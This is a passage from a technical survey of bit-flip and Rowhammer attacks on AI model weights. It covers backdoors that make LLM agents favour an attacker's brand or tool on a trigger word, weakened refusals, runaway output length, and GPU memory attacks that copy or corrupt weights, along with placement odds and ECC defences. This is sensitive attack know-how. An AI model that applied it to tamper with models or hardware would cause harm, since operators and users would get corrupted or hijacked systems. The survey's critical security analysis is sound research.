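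The claim of stealth is weaker than these figures suggest. GPT-4o scored the text under instructions to be as generous as possible, which allowed a score between 60 and 80 for text that could "even be meaningless" so long as a reader could pick out some words. One of the larger models fell from about 90 to between 52 and 61. When asked for the boiling point of water, the damaged Llama replied that it was looking for a simple answer of around three numbers. A user who saw that reply might not suspect an attack, but would think something was wrong.

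Making a model give a specific false answer is harder than making it give any false answer. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) try to make a model answer particular questions with particular wrong answers, such as naming William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States. The attack succeeds if the attacker's keywords appear in the targeted answers and the answers to other questions stay correct. They report doing this with fewer than 50 flips on Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models, with little or no harm to unrelated answers. The attacker needs the weights and must know the target questions in advance.

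Flips in the weights have also weakened models' refusals of harmful requests.

### Hidden triggers and misdirected agents

An attacker can also plant a backdoor that only a certain trigger sets off. Researchers judge a backdoor by how often the trigger produces the result the attacker wants and how often the model behaves as before without the trigger.

OneFlip, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, plants a backdoor in an image classifier with 32-bit floating-point weights by flipping a single bit. Flipping an exponent bit can enlarge one weight so much that a single internal feature decides the answer, and the trigger is a pattern that activates this feature. A single flip can't change an integer weight as much. Flip-S used up to 50 flips to plant backdoors in quantized image classifiers, but the two attacks used different models, so they can't be compared directly.

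Language models now often work as agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps and use outside tools such as shopping sites. *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on such agents called Flip-Agent. The trigger is an ordinary word that users type anyway, so the attacker never has to send the agent anything. For example, the agent recommends Adidas whenever a customer asks for sneakers.

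With a budget of 50 flips and eight different 8-bit models, they tested three variants:

| Where the trigger appears and what changes | Success with the trigger | Same output as before without it |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request; the agent picks the attacker's brand | 92.6–99.2% | 90–100% |
| In results the agent receives midway; it picks the attacker's brand | 22.2–94.4% | 75–95% |
| In the input to a step; the agent calls the attacker's tool | 67.3–100% | 90–98% |

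In the last row, the comparison covers the agent's final output with or without the trigger, because the attacker wants to redirect traffic without changing the recommendation.

The second variant works less well because the trigger has less influence within a much longer text, which for one model can be more than seven times the length of the user's request. This variant is also the easiest to notice. In the worst case, a quarter of the requests without a trigger ended differently from before.

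The researchers also tested Flip-Agent against a defence that no real operator could match, in which the defender knew which bits the attack would choose and could make the 100 most important ones impossible to flip. The attack found other bits, and its success rate on requests containing the trigger stayed above 90% for all six models tested. Flip-Agent therefore doesn't depend on one particular set of bits, but it does assume that the attacker knows the weights and the agent's workflow, and can flip every bit on the final list.

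### Longer outputs

BitHydra makes a language model write much longer answers than it should. Because each token costs money to generate, this raises the bill for everyone who uses the model. The measures of success are the average answer length and the share of answers that reach the maximum length.

A model stops when it picks a special end token. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying that token's row of output weights, w, with the model's internal state, h, and adding up the products. If a flip changes entry j of the end token's row by Δ, then:

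new score = old score + Δ × h_j

Lowering the end token's score makes the model less likely to stop. All other scores stay the same, so the relative probabilities of ordinary words don't change. If the odds of stopping at the end of an answer are 9 to 1 in favour, lowering the end token's score by 10 divides those odds by about 22,000, to roughly 1 to 2,400.

Yan and colleagues tested ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion parameters, with this row stored in INT8. One to four flips made 90% to 100% of the answers reach the 2,048-token limit. For Llama-3-8B, one flip raised the average answer length from 260 tokens to 2,048. The effect was weaker when tokens were sampled more randomly. At the most random setting tested, 71% of Llama's answers reached the limit.

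The researchers call the attack stealthy because the text remains mostly grammatical and readable. But in their examples, the models keep repeating the same praise of Paris, the same goodbyes, or the same list of countries. An operator who tracks average answer length would see the change within minutes. The researchers also say the attack preserves accuracy on tasks, but they measured only readability and grammar.

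### The results side by side

The table covers attacks on the stored weights of language models. The figures for GenBFA come from other researchers' papers.

| Attack and goal | Models and format | Tensors open to attack | Flips | What the attacker knows | Simulated or physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBFA: collapse | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, INT8 | Attention and feed-forward weights | 3 | Weights, sample data | Simulated |
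| SBFA: collapse | Seven models, BF16 | All weights | 1 in all 14 cases | Weights, sample data | Simulated |
| SBFA: collapse | Same models, INT8 only | 8-bit weights | 1 in 11 of 14 cases; 3, 5 and 7 in the others | Weights, sample data | Simulated |
| SBFA: collapse | Same models, INT8 and BF16 | 8-bit weights, biases, normalization weights | 1 in all 14 cases | Weights, sample data | Simulated |
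| SilentStriker: fluent wrong answers | Five models, INT8 | Attention and feed-forward weights | 50 | Weights, two questions | Simulated |
| SilentStriker: fluent wrong answers | Same models, FP4 | Attention and feed-forward weights | 100 | Weights, two questions | Simulated |
| TFL: chosen false answers | Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models, floating point and INT8 | Weights in a preset range of layers | Under 50 | Weights, target questions | Counted in a software search |
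| BitHydra: longer outputs | Ten models, INT8 | The end token's output weights | 1–4 | Weights, four prompts | Simulated |
| Flip-Agent: misdirected agents | Eight models, 8-bit | All parameters | 50 | Weights, sample prompts, workflow | Simulated |
| Invisible Hands: collapse | Six models, INT8 | Weights in one layer | Up to 16 | Claimed: architecture only | Simulated |
| Invisible Hands: collapse | Four models, INT4 | Weights in one layer | 1, 3, 12 and 24 | Claimed: architecture only | Simulated |

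The flip counts can't be used to rank the attacks, because breaking a model takes fewer flips than making it fail in a particular way, and because the counts for SilentStriker and Flip-Agent are budgets that the researchers set in advance. Under SilentStriker, one INT8 model's accuracy had already collapsed after 20 flips. Invisible Hands ruined a 4-bit Llama-2-7B with one flip, so the counts also don't show that 4-bit weights are safer than 8-bit ones.

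The last column shows the weak point of this literature. In the simulated attacks, researchers change a number in software, so every chosen bit flips and no other bit does. Karamat and colleagues describe one physical attack on a language model. The attack, LLWRA, reduced GPT-2's accuracy from 78% to below 5%. It used Rowhammer on the records the computer uses to find data in memory, so that the model read the wrong blocks of weights. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is far smaller than the models in the table.

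### Do damaging bits carry over to related models?

Invisible Hands appears to remove the attacker's need to know the victim's weights. The attacker studies a public model with the same architecture, finds the vulnerable positions and flips the same positions in the victim model. Almalky and colleagues say that the architecture determines these positions and that they stay the same after fine-tuning.

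Their experiments don't test the attack on a victim whose weights differ from the public copy. The experiments used one set of science questions to choose the bits, then measured the damage on other tasks in the same public models. Performance collapsed on all of these tasks, so an attacker who has the weights but lacks the data does not need to know what the victim uses the model for.

There is also good reason to doubt that an architecture determines which bit positions are vulnerable. The neurons inside a layer have no natural order, so shuffling them along with their connections moves the weights without changing the network's outputs. There is therefore no reason to expect two models trained separately from different random starting points to have an important weight in the same position, even if their architectures are identical. Vulnerable bits can carry over only between models that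 share some training history, although a weakness of a whole layer or type of tensor, such as the one CoarseHammer uses, could be more general.

Wang and colleagues tested models that share a base. Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, and developers usually build them on an existing language model. The researchers found damaging bits in Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, then flipped the bits at the same positions in nine vision-language models, three built on each, without searching again. The same flip could change a weight by a different amount in a vision-language model, because its weights can differ from the original's and each model had its own quantization scales.

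For Mistral, nearly all the bits that damaged the language model also damaged the vision-language models. GenBFA's method had picked 64 bits. When flipped one at a time, 62 of them cut the language model's accuracy by at least half, and 62 or 63 did the same in each vision-language model.

The bit flips badly damaged Llama-2 as well as the vision-language models built on it. In Llama-2, 61 of the 64 flips raised perplexity from 8 to over 1,000. The vision-language models seem more vulnerable when measured by accuracy, because each of the 64 flips at least halved their accuracy and only one did so for Llama-2, but this difference comes mostly from the scoring. The intact Llama-2 scored 47.1% on a test where guessing scores 25%, so falling to chance would reduce its accuracy by only 47%, just short of half. The vision-language models answered open-ended questions about pictures, on which a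 broken model scores close to zero.

Gemma-2 was much harder to damage. None of the 64 bits from GenBFA's method reduced its accuracy by even a tenth. The 2019 search found three bits that at least halved the language model's accuracy, and five or six that did so in the vision-language models. Gemma was also the hardest family for SBFA to ruin through 8-bit weights alone. The researchers suspect that Gemma has fewer extreme intermediate values, but they have not tested this.

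So an attacker with a public model related to the victim can be nearly as dangerous as one with the victim's own weights, at least for some models. It is still unclear how much the two models' weights can differ before flipping the same bits stops working, because the study did not measure that difference. Yan and colleagues found that BitHydra still pushed 81% to 94% of answers to the length limit on three models after LoRA fine-tuning, but they don't make clear whether they reused the old bits or searched for new ones.

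The vision-language study also matched bits by tensor name, weight index and bit position within the weight. Bits that match on all three can still be stored in different memory cells in two models, and the attacker needs a cell that can flip.

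## Whether the needed bits can be flipped

An attacker hammering real memory may flip fewer bits than in a software simulation if no available cell can make a chosen change. The attacker may also flip more, because hammering can affect other cells. In one experiment described below, a plan for 112 flips produced 3,409.

An operating system keeps each 4 KiB page of data in a frame, a 4 KiB slot of physical memory. The attacker searches frames for flippable bits, then needs the victim's page to be in a frame with a flippable bit in the right position. Exact-bit placement requires particular chosen bits to flip, while any-bit placement requires only that some bit within a target tensor flips.

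### The two placement formulas

Abumandour and colleagues give a formula for each kind of placement. In both, p is the probability that hammering can flip a given bit, and m is the number of frames the attacker has searched.

Suppose an attack needs r exact bits, each in a different page. The formula divides the frames equally, so each bit has m/r frames to try. A single frame fails with probability 1 − p, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^(m/r). At least one frame must work for every one of the r bits, which gives:

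P_exact = (1 − (1 − p)^(m/r))^r

For any-bit placement, L is the total number of target bits and C is the number of pages that hold them, so an average page holds L/C target bits. Each page has m/C frames to try, and each frame offers one chance per target bit in the page. Over all C pages that makes mL/C chances, and the attacker gets at least one flip unless they all fail:

P_any = 1 − (1 − p)^(mL/C)

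Searching 1 GiB of memory covers 262,144 frames. At 0.01 flippable bits per million (p = 10^−8), that gigabyte holds about 86 flippable bits. An attack that needs one exact bit then succeeds with probability 0.0026. Any-bit placement succeeds with probability at least 0.948 on each of the six image and audio networks. The 0.948 figure corresponds to about 1,130 target bits per page, or 35 biases of 32 bits each.

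Even the most resistant of the 40 measured DDR4 modules had 11 times that rate. At the median of 33 per million, an attack that needs one exact bit is almost certain to succeed. The next table gives P_exact for 1 GiB at the lowest, median and highest measured rates. Its rows use flip counts from earlier attacks: one for SBFA, three for GenBFA, 13 for the 8-bit ResNet-18 and 50 for SilentStriker. The row for 28 flips uses the average that a white-box search needed on ResNet-20, a small image classifier.

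| Exact bits needed | 0.11 per million | 33 per million | 2,065 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.9998 | Almost 1 |
| 3 | 9 × 10^−7 | 0.84 | Almost 1 |
| 13 | 3 × 10^−35 | 8 × 10^−5 | Almost 1 |
| 28 | 2 × 10^−84 | 8 × 10^−17 | Almost 1 |
| 50 | 10^−162 | 10^−40 | 0.999 |

A typical DDR4 module has enough flippable cells for a one-flip attack. On the most resistant module, the shortage of such cells is a serious obstacle unless the attacker has several bits to choose from. The chance of reaching at least one of SBFA's single-flip targets on that module is 21% to 78% for the BF16 models, which had 8 to 53 targets, but only about 6% for the 8-bit weights, which usually had two. Quantization therefore makes the attack harder on that module, even though one flip is enough in both formats.

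The formula gives many-flip attacks that need 28 exact bits a chance of about 10^−16 on the median module, which would rule them out. That result depends heavily on how the formula allocates the frames.

### Testing the assumptions

The formula divides the frames among the target bits before the attacker knows which frames are useful. With 28 bits, each has only 9,362 frames to try, and its chance of success is 0.27. A real attacker could search all the memory first and match pages to frames afterwards. At 33 flippable bits per million, any given position in a page can flip in about 8.7 of the 262,144 frames, and two target bits will rarely compete for the same frame. If any frame can serve any bit, the probability is approximately:

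(1 − (1 − p)^m)^r

This gives 0.995 for 28 exact bits and 0.99 for 50. The figure of 10^−16 therefore comes almost entirely from the even split. Abumandour and colleagues drop the split in their own simulations, where any frame can hold any target page.

Without the split, an attacker has an even chance of being able to flip one exact bit when 2.6 bits per million are flippable, and all of 28 exact bits when about 14 per million are. A 28-flip attack therefore needs memory roughly five times as vulnerable as a one-flip attack does, or must search five times as much memory. On the most resistant module, the 28-flip attack still has only about a 5 × 10^−44 chance of success.

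This assumes that the chosen bits are in different pages. Two chosen bits in the same page need one frame where both positions can flip, and on the median module the chance of finding one in 1 GiB is about 0.0003. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) also found such a frame unlikely, using a formula that accounts for flip direction as well, and its attack changes at most one bit per page. The paper puts the chance of finding a frame for a single chosen bit at nearly 1 with only 128 MB of memory. With that much memory and 33 flippable bits per million, the chance would be 66%, so the paper must assume more vulnerable memory.

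The formulas also treat cells as independent, but measurements on a DDR3 module contradict this. *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) found 35,000 to 47,000 flippable bits in each bank, a division of the memory that held 65,536 pages on the test machine. If those bits were independent, between 24% and 32% of the vulnerable pages would have two or more. The measured share was over 60%, so flippable bits cluster. Clustering makes any-bit placement a little less likely than the formula predicts, because fewer frames have a flippable bit, but a page that lands on such a frame tends to receive several flips. Placement for an exact bit depends more on whether some positions within a page are weaker than others. If a module has no weak cells at the position the attacker needs, searching more memory will not help.

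Neither formula has a term for flip direction, but the measured flip rates partly account for it. The measurement of the 40 modules used pseudorandom data, so about half of the cells that flip in only one direction would have held a value they could not flip, and the rates exclude those cells. The rates suit a module whose cells are evenly divided between the two directions, such as the one that Guo and colleagues searched for their TFL attack. It had 2,736,537 bits that could flip from 0 to 1 and 2,753,496 that could flip from 1 to 0. On a module with an uneven split, an attacker who needs the rarer direction would do worse than the formulas predict.

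The direction in which a cell flips can also change after a restart, because many memory controllers scramble data with a random seed chosen at boot. A cell that turned a 1 into a 0 before the restart may turn a 0 into a 1 after it. Yao and colleagues found that the weak cells stayed in the same places, so they could update an old map of the memory in minutes, whereas making the original map took about five hours per bank.

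Both formulas assume that a flippable bit flips whenever the attacker hammers it. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three DDR4 modules by hammering one row in each module ten times. The number of flips varied widely with short hammering but became stable on all three modules with longer hammering. The assumption is therefore reasonable for an attacker with enough time, although a stable number of flips does not prove that the same cells flipped each time.

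P_any is the probability that at least one flip succeeds, whereas P_exact is the probability that the whole attack succeeds. CoarseHammer usually needs more than one flip, so comparing 0.948 with 0.0026 overstates its advantage.

### Searching only among flippable bits

DeepHammer avoids the problem of exact-bit placement by mapping the memory before choosing the bits. If the most damaging bit has no suitable cell, the search moves on to the next most damaging bit. This is the main objection to judging white-box attacks by P_exact, because the formula describes an attacker who chooses the bits without looking at the memory.

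Yao and colleagues tested DeepHammer on 12 pairings of an 8-bit network with a dataset of images or spoken commands. It took 2 to 24 flips to bring each network roughly to chance accuracy. They flipped the bits by hammering real DDR3 memory in a desktop with an Intel Ivy Bridge processor, a generation launched in 2012. Each attack took less than 10 minutes once the map and the list of bits were ready.

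They then tried the search with a random 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the roughly 600,000 flippable bits they had found. Attacks on AlexNet and VGG-11, with 61 million and 132 million parameters, succeeded even at 0.1%. The attack on VGG-16 failed only at 0.1%. On ResNet-20, which has just 270,000 parameters, the attack reduced accuracy to 15.75% instead of 10% when 1% of the flippable bits remained, and it failed at 0.1%.

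Yao and colleagues attribute this to ResNet-20's size. It fills only about 66 pages, so the search has few alternatives when a good bit can't be flipped. VGG-11 fills about 32,000 pages. An 8-bit language model with 8 billion parameters would fill about 2 million, which suggests a search of this kind would have even more alternatives, but the experiments did not include language models.

Abumandour and colleagues compared CoarseHammer in simulation with DeepHammer, the 2019 search by Rakin and colleagues, and B3FA, an attack that needs only part of the weights. Each attack could make up to 32 flips. For each of the six image and audio networks, they generated 400 random 1 GiB maps of flippable bits at each of four rates, from 0.01 to 10 flippable bits per million.

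CoarseHammer reduced accuracy to chance more often than the other three attacks on every network at every rate. At the lowest rate, it succeeded in up to 84% of runs, while the others never succeeded. DeepHammer landed more flips than CoarseHammer on every network at the two lowest rates, so a shortage of flippable bits does not explain its lower success. Its flips were in 8-bit weights, where each does much less damage than a flip in a 32-bit bias.

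The results were closer when success meant losing only a tenth of the original accuracy, with DeepHammer doing better in 4 of the 24 combinations of network and rate. The simulated rates stop at 10 per million, below the DDR4 median, so the comparison covers only memory that is hard to attack, not a typical module.

The 2019 search and B3FA choose their bits without using the map of flippable cells. Neither reduced any network to chance accuracy at any rate of flippable cells tested, and Abumandour and colleagues attribute this to how few of the chosen bits could flip. But at 10 flippable cells per million, 1 GiB of memory has a 93% chance of containing a frame where a given bit can flip, so a shortage of cells cannot fully explain the failure. The simulation also let these attacks keep only their first chosen flip on each page, which may explain much of the failure on the small networks,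 since the smallest fills only about six pages. On the larger networks, missing one or two flips may have kept accuracy above chance.

### The desktop experiment

CoarseHammer has also run on real hardware, against a program that loaded its model with PyTorch. The desktop ran up-to-date Linux on an Intel Coffee Lake processor, a generation from 2017, and its memory had Targeted Row Refresh, the built-in Rowhammer countermeasure. Abumandour and colleagues searched 1 GiB of that memory for flippable bits and kept a small set of useful frames. The attack did not need access to the model file.

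With 16 frames, the median accuracy of all four language models on MMLU fell to 25%, the same as guessing. The results for the smaller networks were almost as bad.

| Model | Flips landed per load, on average | Median accuracy after the attack | Chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four language models | 64 to 67 | 25.0% | 25% |
| ResNet8 | 2.7 | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| ResNet18 | 11.7 | 9.3% | 11.2% |
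| ResNet50 | 9.7 | 21.6% | 11.2% |
| MobileNetV1 | 3.9 | 52.8% | 50% |
| DS-CNN | 2.8 | 9.9% | 9.6% |

ResNet50, which started at 96.1%, was the only one to stay well above chance, possibly because it received an average of 9.7 flips, fewer than the 14 its median successful run needed in simulation. The language models received about as many flips as were allowed in the simulated runs, most of which succeeded. The hardware results therefore agree well with the simulation.

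The attacker could not choose which target page landed in which frame. This hardly mattered for the language models, because on average at least 15 of the 16 frames received a target page. ResNet8 has only about nine target pages, and fewer than five of the 16 frames received one. With four frames instead of 16, at least one flip landed in 98.9% or more of the loads for the language models, ResNet18 and ResNet50, but in fewer than half for ResNet8 and DS-CNN.

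A flip that misses the target tensor can hit the program's records and crash the program. With 16 frames, fewer than 3% of runs on the small networks crashed. None of the language models crashed, even with 128 frames, because their normalization weights fill whole pages and leave little other data there to hit.

This is the strongest evidence so far that Rowhammer can ruin a current quantized language model. Its main weakness is that it comes from one desktop. For each frame count, the attacker reused the same frames in every load, so thousands of loads tested the same weak cells. A different memory module could give better or worse results. The models also ran from ordinary memory. A commercial service would usually keep them on a graphics card, where flips can be much scarcer, as in the CacheTrap experiment.

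### Flips the attacker did not want

Extra flips are a problem for an attacker who wants a model to misbehave in a particular way and otherwise work normally. They usually don't matter to one who only wants to wreck the model with CoarseHammer. But DeepHammer, which also aims for collapse, did less damage when extra bits flipped, so Yao and colleagues hammered in a way that avoided flipping the other weak cells in a page.

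Roy and colleagues measured how much unwanted flips affect backdoors in image classifiers. They used one DDR4 module each from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and found flippable bits in 7.1%, 36.7% and 60.9% of the pages they searched, respectively. They then ran two earlier attacks on these modules and counted every flip the hammering caused. OneFlip is designed to flip a single bit in a network with 32-bit weights, and the attack from *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* is designed to flip one bit per page in an 8-bit network. The table gives the results for VGG-16, which classified about 93% of clean images correctly before the attacks.

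| Module | Pages with flippable bits | Flips planned and caused, one-per-page attack | Accuracy on clean images after OneFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 7.1% | 95 planned, 539 caused | 75.2% |
| Micron | 36.7% | 112 planned, 3,409 caused | 52.5% |
| Samsung | 60.9% | 105 planned, 3,341 caused | 66.7% |

With OneFlip, the unwanted flips fell in 32-bit floating-point weights, where flipping a single exponent bit can do enormous damage. The classifier's accuracy dropped from 93% to 52.5%, which an operator would probably notice. The one-per-page attack caused far more unwanted flips, but they fell in 8-bit weights, and average accuracy on clean images stayed at 91.8%. However, its backdoor trigger produced the attacker's answer only about 63% of the time.

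ROBBIN, the attack that Roy and colleagues propose, starts from the flips that a particular module actually produces and takes all of them into account when choosing where to place the model's pages. On all three modules, the trigger worked at least about 90% of the time, and accuracy on clean images stayed above 83%. ROBBIN made between 201 and 434 flips in the 8-bit VGG-16, many more than the 12 or 84 that older backdoor attacks needed on ResNet-20 in software. A low flip count is therefore a poor guide to which attack will work in real memory. *BridgeHammer* (2026), which attacks memory shared between a processor and its built-in graphics unit, also designs its backdoor around one module's flips.

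The 90% figure overstates ROBBIN's power, because the trigger can also work on an undamaged model. When Roy and colleagues kept ResNet-20's weights out of the vulnerable pages of the Micron module, the trigger still worked 62% of the time on the 8-bit version and 49% on the 32-bit version. The flips raised those rates to 95% and 90%, gains of 33 and 41 percentage points.

ROBBIN also requires the attacker to know the weights, control which frames hold the model's pages, and map the victim's own memory module in advance, since a backdoor built for one module may fail on another.

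Unwanted flips could also spoil attacks that need the language model to keep working, such as SilentStriker, TFL and Flip-Agent. Suppose one of them needs 50 exact bits in 50 different pages. On a module with 33 flippable bits per million, each page contains about one other flippable bit, so hammering would cause roughly 54 extra flips unless the attacker could suppress them. Most would be harmless in 8-bit weights, but about that many random flips can occasionally ruin a language model, so an attack designed to go unnoticed would sometimes break the model.

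## Which memory and hosting arrangements expose a model

The placement odds for real memory are based on DDR4, which ordinary desktops and many servers use. Most large language models run on GPUs, which use other types of memory, and until 2025 nobody had shown that Rowhammer could flip bits on a separate graphics card.

When a GPU server starts, it normally loads the weights into CPU memory (DDR4 or DDR5) and then copies them to GPU memory. The model runs from the GPU copy, usually with the KV cache in the same memory. If a bit in the weights flips in CPU memory before the copy, the error is copied to the GPU too. A flip there after the copy has no effect unless the server reloads the model from CPU memory. To corrupt the weights of a model that is already running, an attacker has to reach GPU memory.

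Consumer cards, workstation cards and some server cards use GDDR memory. The NVIDIA RTX A6000, a 48 GB workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, has GDDR6, and the newer RTX 5090 has GDDR7. Large server GPUs such as the A100 and H100 use HBM, which is made of stacked memory chips.

### Sharing a GPU

A Rowhammer attacker has to run a program on the card, so someone who can only send prompts to a model cannot carry out the attack. The attacker's data must also be in the same memory bank as the victim's, because hammering disturbs only nearby rows within a bank.

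With time slicing, users' programs take turns on the whole GPU, and their data can stay in its memory between turns. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) gives a default turn of 250 milliseconds, long enough for about 11 of the A6000's refresh periods. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service instead runs several users' programs on one GPU at the same time.

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a card in hardware and gives each customer separate memory channels, so two customers never share a bank. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode assigns one or more whole GPUs to a single virtual machine. Lin and colleagues conclude that neither arrangement lets one customer hammer another's data. Their conclusion follows from how the memory is divided, but they did not test it. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) excludes MIG because it runs mainly on server GPUs with HBM, which no one had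 attacked successfully.

Renting a whole card keeps other customers off it but does not protect against hostile code that the customer runs by mistake. If the insurer's photo classifier had a card to itself, a malicious software package on the same machine could still hammer the card's memory. The later GPU attacks apply here because they need only an unprivileged program.

### GPUHammer

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. Lin and colleagues attacked an A6000 with ECC off, and assumed that attacker and victim shared it by time slicing. GPU memory is harder to hammer than CPU memory because each read takes four to five times as long and the refresh period is only 22 milliseconds. The researchers ran many threads at once to open rows quickly enough, and also got past a built-in countermeasure similar to Targeted Row Refresh.

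The attack produced eight bit flips in four banks. The weakest GDDR6 cell flipped after a nearby row was opened about 12,300 times, not much more than the 10,000 reported for DDR4. But the attack could open each row only about 16,000 times per refresh period, so it could flip only the weakest cells.

The researchers attacked five image classifiers that sort photographs into 1,000 categories and store their weights in FP16. They chose four memory cells that flip from 0 to 1 and made 50 attempts with each cell on each model. Every attempt shifted the model in memory so that a different weight lay on the cell. The table gives the average accuracy of the five models after the most damaging attempt.

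| Weak cell | Bit it flips in an FP16 weight | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Top exponent bit | 71.26% | 0.08% |
| D3 | Top exponent bit | 71.26% | 0.09% |
| B1 | Lowest mantissa bit | 71.26% | 71.24% |
| B2 | Mantissa bit 6 | 71.26% | 71.24% |

ResNet50, the most accurate of the five models, fell from 80.26% to 0.08% with one exponent cell and 0.02% with the other, both below the 0.1% expected from guessing. These figures are the worst of 50 attempts, so they slightly overstate the effect of a single attempt. With cell D1, eight attempts were enough to remove over 99% of the accuracy on average.

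### Why the position of the byte matters

D1, D3 and B2 all flip bit 6 of a byte from 0 to 1. An FP16 weight takes up two bytes, and the GPU stores the low byte first. D1 and D3 hit the second byte, where bit 6 is the top exponent bit, so the flip multiplies the weight by 65,536. B2 did nothing because it hits the first byte, where bit 6 is a mantissa bit that changes the weight by at most a sixteenth.

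Shifting the model in memory lets the attacker choose which weight to damage, but not which bit of it. The memory manager in the experiment places data in steps of 256 bytes, a whole number of FP16 weights, so a vulnerable cell lines up with the same bit of whichever weight is stored there. The one repeatable flip that CacheTrap lists for an A6000 had the same limitation, since it always fell on a mantissa bit.

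FP32 weights take up four bytes, and the top exponent bit is bit 6 of the fourth. None of the eight cells fell in that position, and the attack did little damage to FP32 models. D1 and D3 must both have fallen in the second byte, where flipping bit 6 changes a weight by at most one part in 512. This was due to luck rather than any protection from the format. A cell that falls in the second byte of an FP16 number has an even chance of falling in the fourth byte of an FP32 number, so two such cells would both miss the fourth byte a quarter of the time. The researchers expected to find a suitable cell if they searched more banks.

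The same two cells would have different effects in other formats. The experiments covered only FP16 and FP32, so the other rows are calculations.

| Weight format | What D1 or D3 hits | Effect of a flip from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | Top exponent bit | × 65,536 |
| BF16 | Top exponent bit | × 2^128 |
| FP32 | A middle mantissa bit | At most 0.2% |
| INT8, symmetric | The bit worth 64 | Adds about half the largest weight |
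| FP8 E4M3, scaled | Top exponent bit | Usually none, because the bit is already 1 |

In INT8, small negative weights also have a 1 in this position, so the cells could change only about half of the weights. But each weight fills one byte, so B2 would do as much damage as D1 and D3. Quantization makes more of the weak cells usable but limits the damage each can cause. A cell that falls in the right byte of a quantized model's FP32 normalization weights or FP16 scales could still be as damaging as in the FP16 classifiers.

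### Attacks on GPU page tables

Flipping a few bits in random places is a poor way to change chosen weights, but one flip can be enough if it corrupts a page table. Page tables control access to memory by mapping a program's addresses to physical memory, and NVIDIA GPUs keep them on the card itself. If a flip makes an entry in the attacker's page table point to another page table, the attacker can edit the mappings and then read or change anything in the card's memory, including the model's weights.

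Three attacks published in 2026, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, did this. Two teams developed GDDRHammer and GeForge independently, and both attacks then took control of the host computer. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that they needed the IOMMU to be off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the computer's main memory a device such as a GPU can reach, and it is off by default on many machines. GPUBreach took over the host with the IOMMU on, by corrupting data that the GPU's driver trusts.

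In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues used such access to copy a language model's weights out of GPU memory. Separately, they changed a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, which cut the accuracy of models from as much as 80% to 0%. FrameFlip corrupted a CPU library in much the same way, but its attacker had to hammer the memory holding the instruction, while the GPUBreach attacker could overwrite the instruction directly.

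Quantization and secrecy offer little protection against an attacker who can read and write the model's memory. Such an attacker can write any value regardless of the weight format, and becomes a white-box attacker by reading the weights, even if the owner never published them.

All three attacks needed ECC to be off. That was realistic, because Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

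### GPUThor

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) spends more of each refresh period on the rows that cause flips. The earlier attacks spent much of that time on decoy rows, which they needed to get past the memory's built-in countermeasure. GPUThor opened the flip-causing rows up to 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did. With ECC off, the researchers hammered four banks on each of four NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards, for 24 hours per bank.

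The next table converts their counts, and those of the earlier attacks, into flippable bits per million. A gigabyte holds about 8,590 million bits.

| Attack | Card | Flips per GB | Flippable bits per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | 0.0019 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 | 0.0021 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | 0.0052 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 | 0.088 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 8.5 |
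| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 8.7 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 13 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 44 |

All four earlier attacks found fewer flippable bits per million than the most resistant of the 40 DDR4 modules, which had 0.11. GPUThor raises the rate on three of the cards to between a quarter and two-fifths of the DDR4 median of 33 per million, and on the A5000 to slightly above that median. Lin and colleagues say the A5000 is close to the worst DDR4 memory because they compare it with an earlier attack that found 550,000 flips per gigabyte, or 64 per million. The A5000 is near the middle of the 40 modules, whose rates reached 2,065 per million.

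The headline figure of 23,500 times more flips than GPUHammer comes from comparing GPUThor on the A5000 with GPUHammer on the A6000. On the same card, the difference was smaller, with GPUThor finding 143 times as many flips on the A5000 and 2,602 times as many on the A6000. Taking over the host of an A6000, including the search for a usable flip, took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's method and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's.

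At a similar rate, the odds of placing a chosen bit over a weak cell are lower than on DDR4, because NVIDIA's driver normally allocates memory in pages of 2 MB instead of 4 KiB. A gigabyte then has only 512 positions for a page. Even on the A5000, the chance that any of them puts the chosen bit over a weak cell is about 2%. A memory manager that allocates in smaller steps, like the one in the GPUHammer experiment, gives the attacker far more positions to try. How the serving software allocates memory may matter as much as the number of weak cells.

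### What ECC stops and what it misses

On NVIDIA's A6000, ECC stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. Lin and colleagues inferred this from the card's behavior, because NVIDIA does not publish the layout. An attack's outcome depends on how many bits flip within the same 16 bytes.

| Flips in the same 16 bytes | What ECC does | Cases in the tests with ECC off |
|---|---|---|
| One | Corrects the bit | Over 99% of the 188,584 flips |
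| Two | Detects the error but cannot repair it, and the GPU stops | 387 |
| Three | Can mistake them for one error and flip a fourth bit | 2 |

The most vulnerable card, the A5000, accounted for 306 of the 387 double flips and both triple flips.

ECC would have corrected all eight of GPUHammer's bit flips, since each was in a different row. Because ECC corrects isolated flips, it also stops nearly every attack that flips a single bit of a weight, including the most damaging exponent bit.

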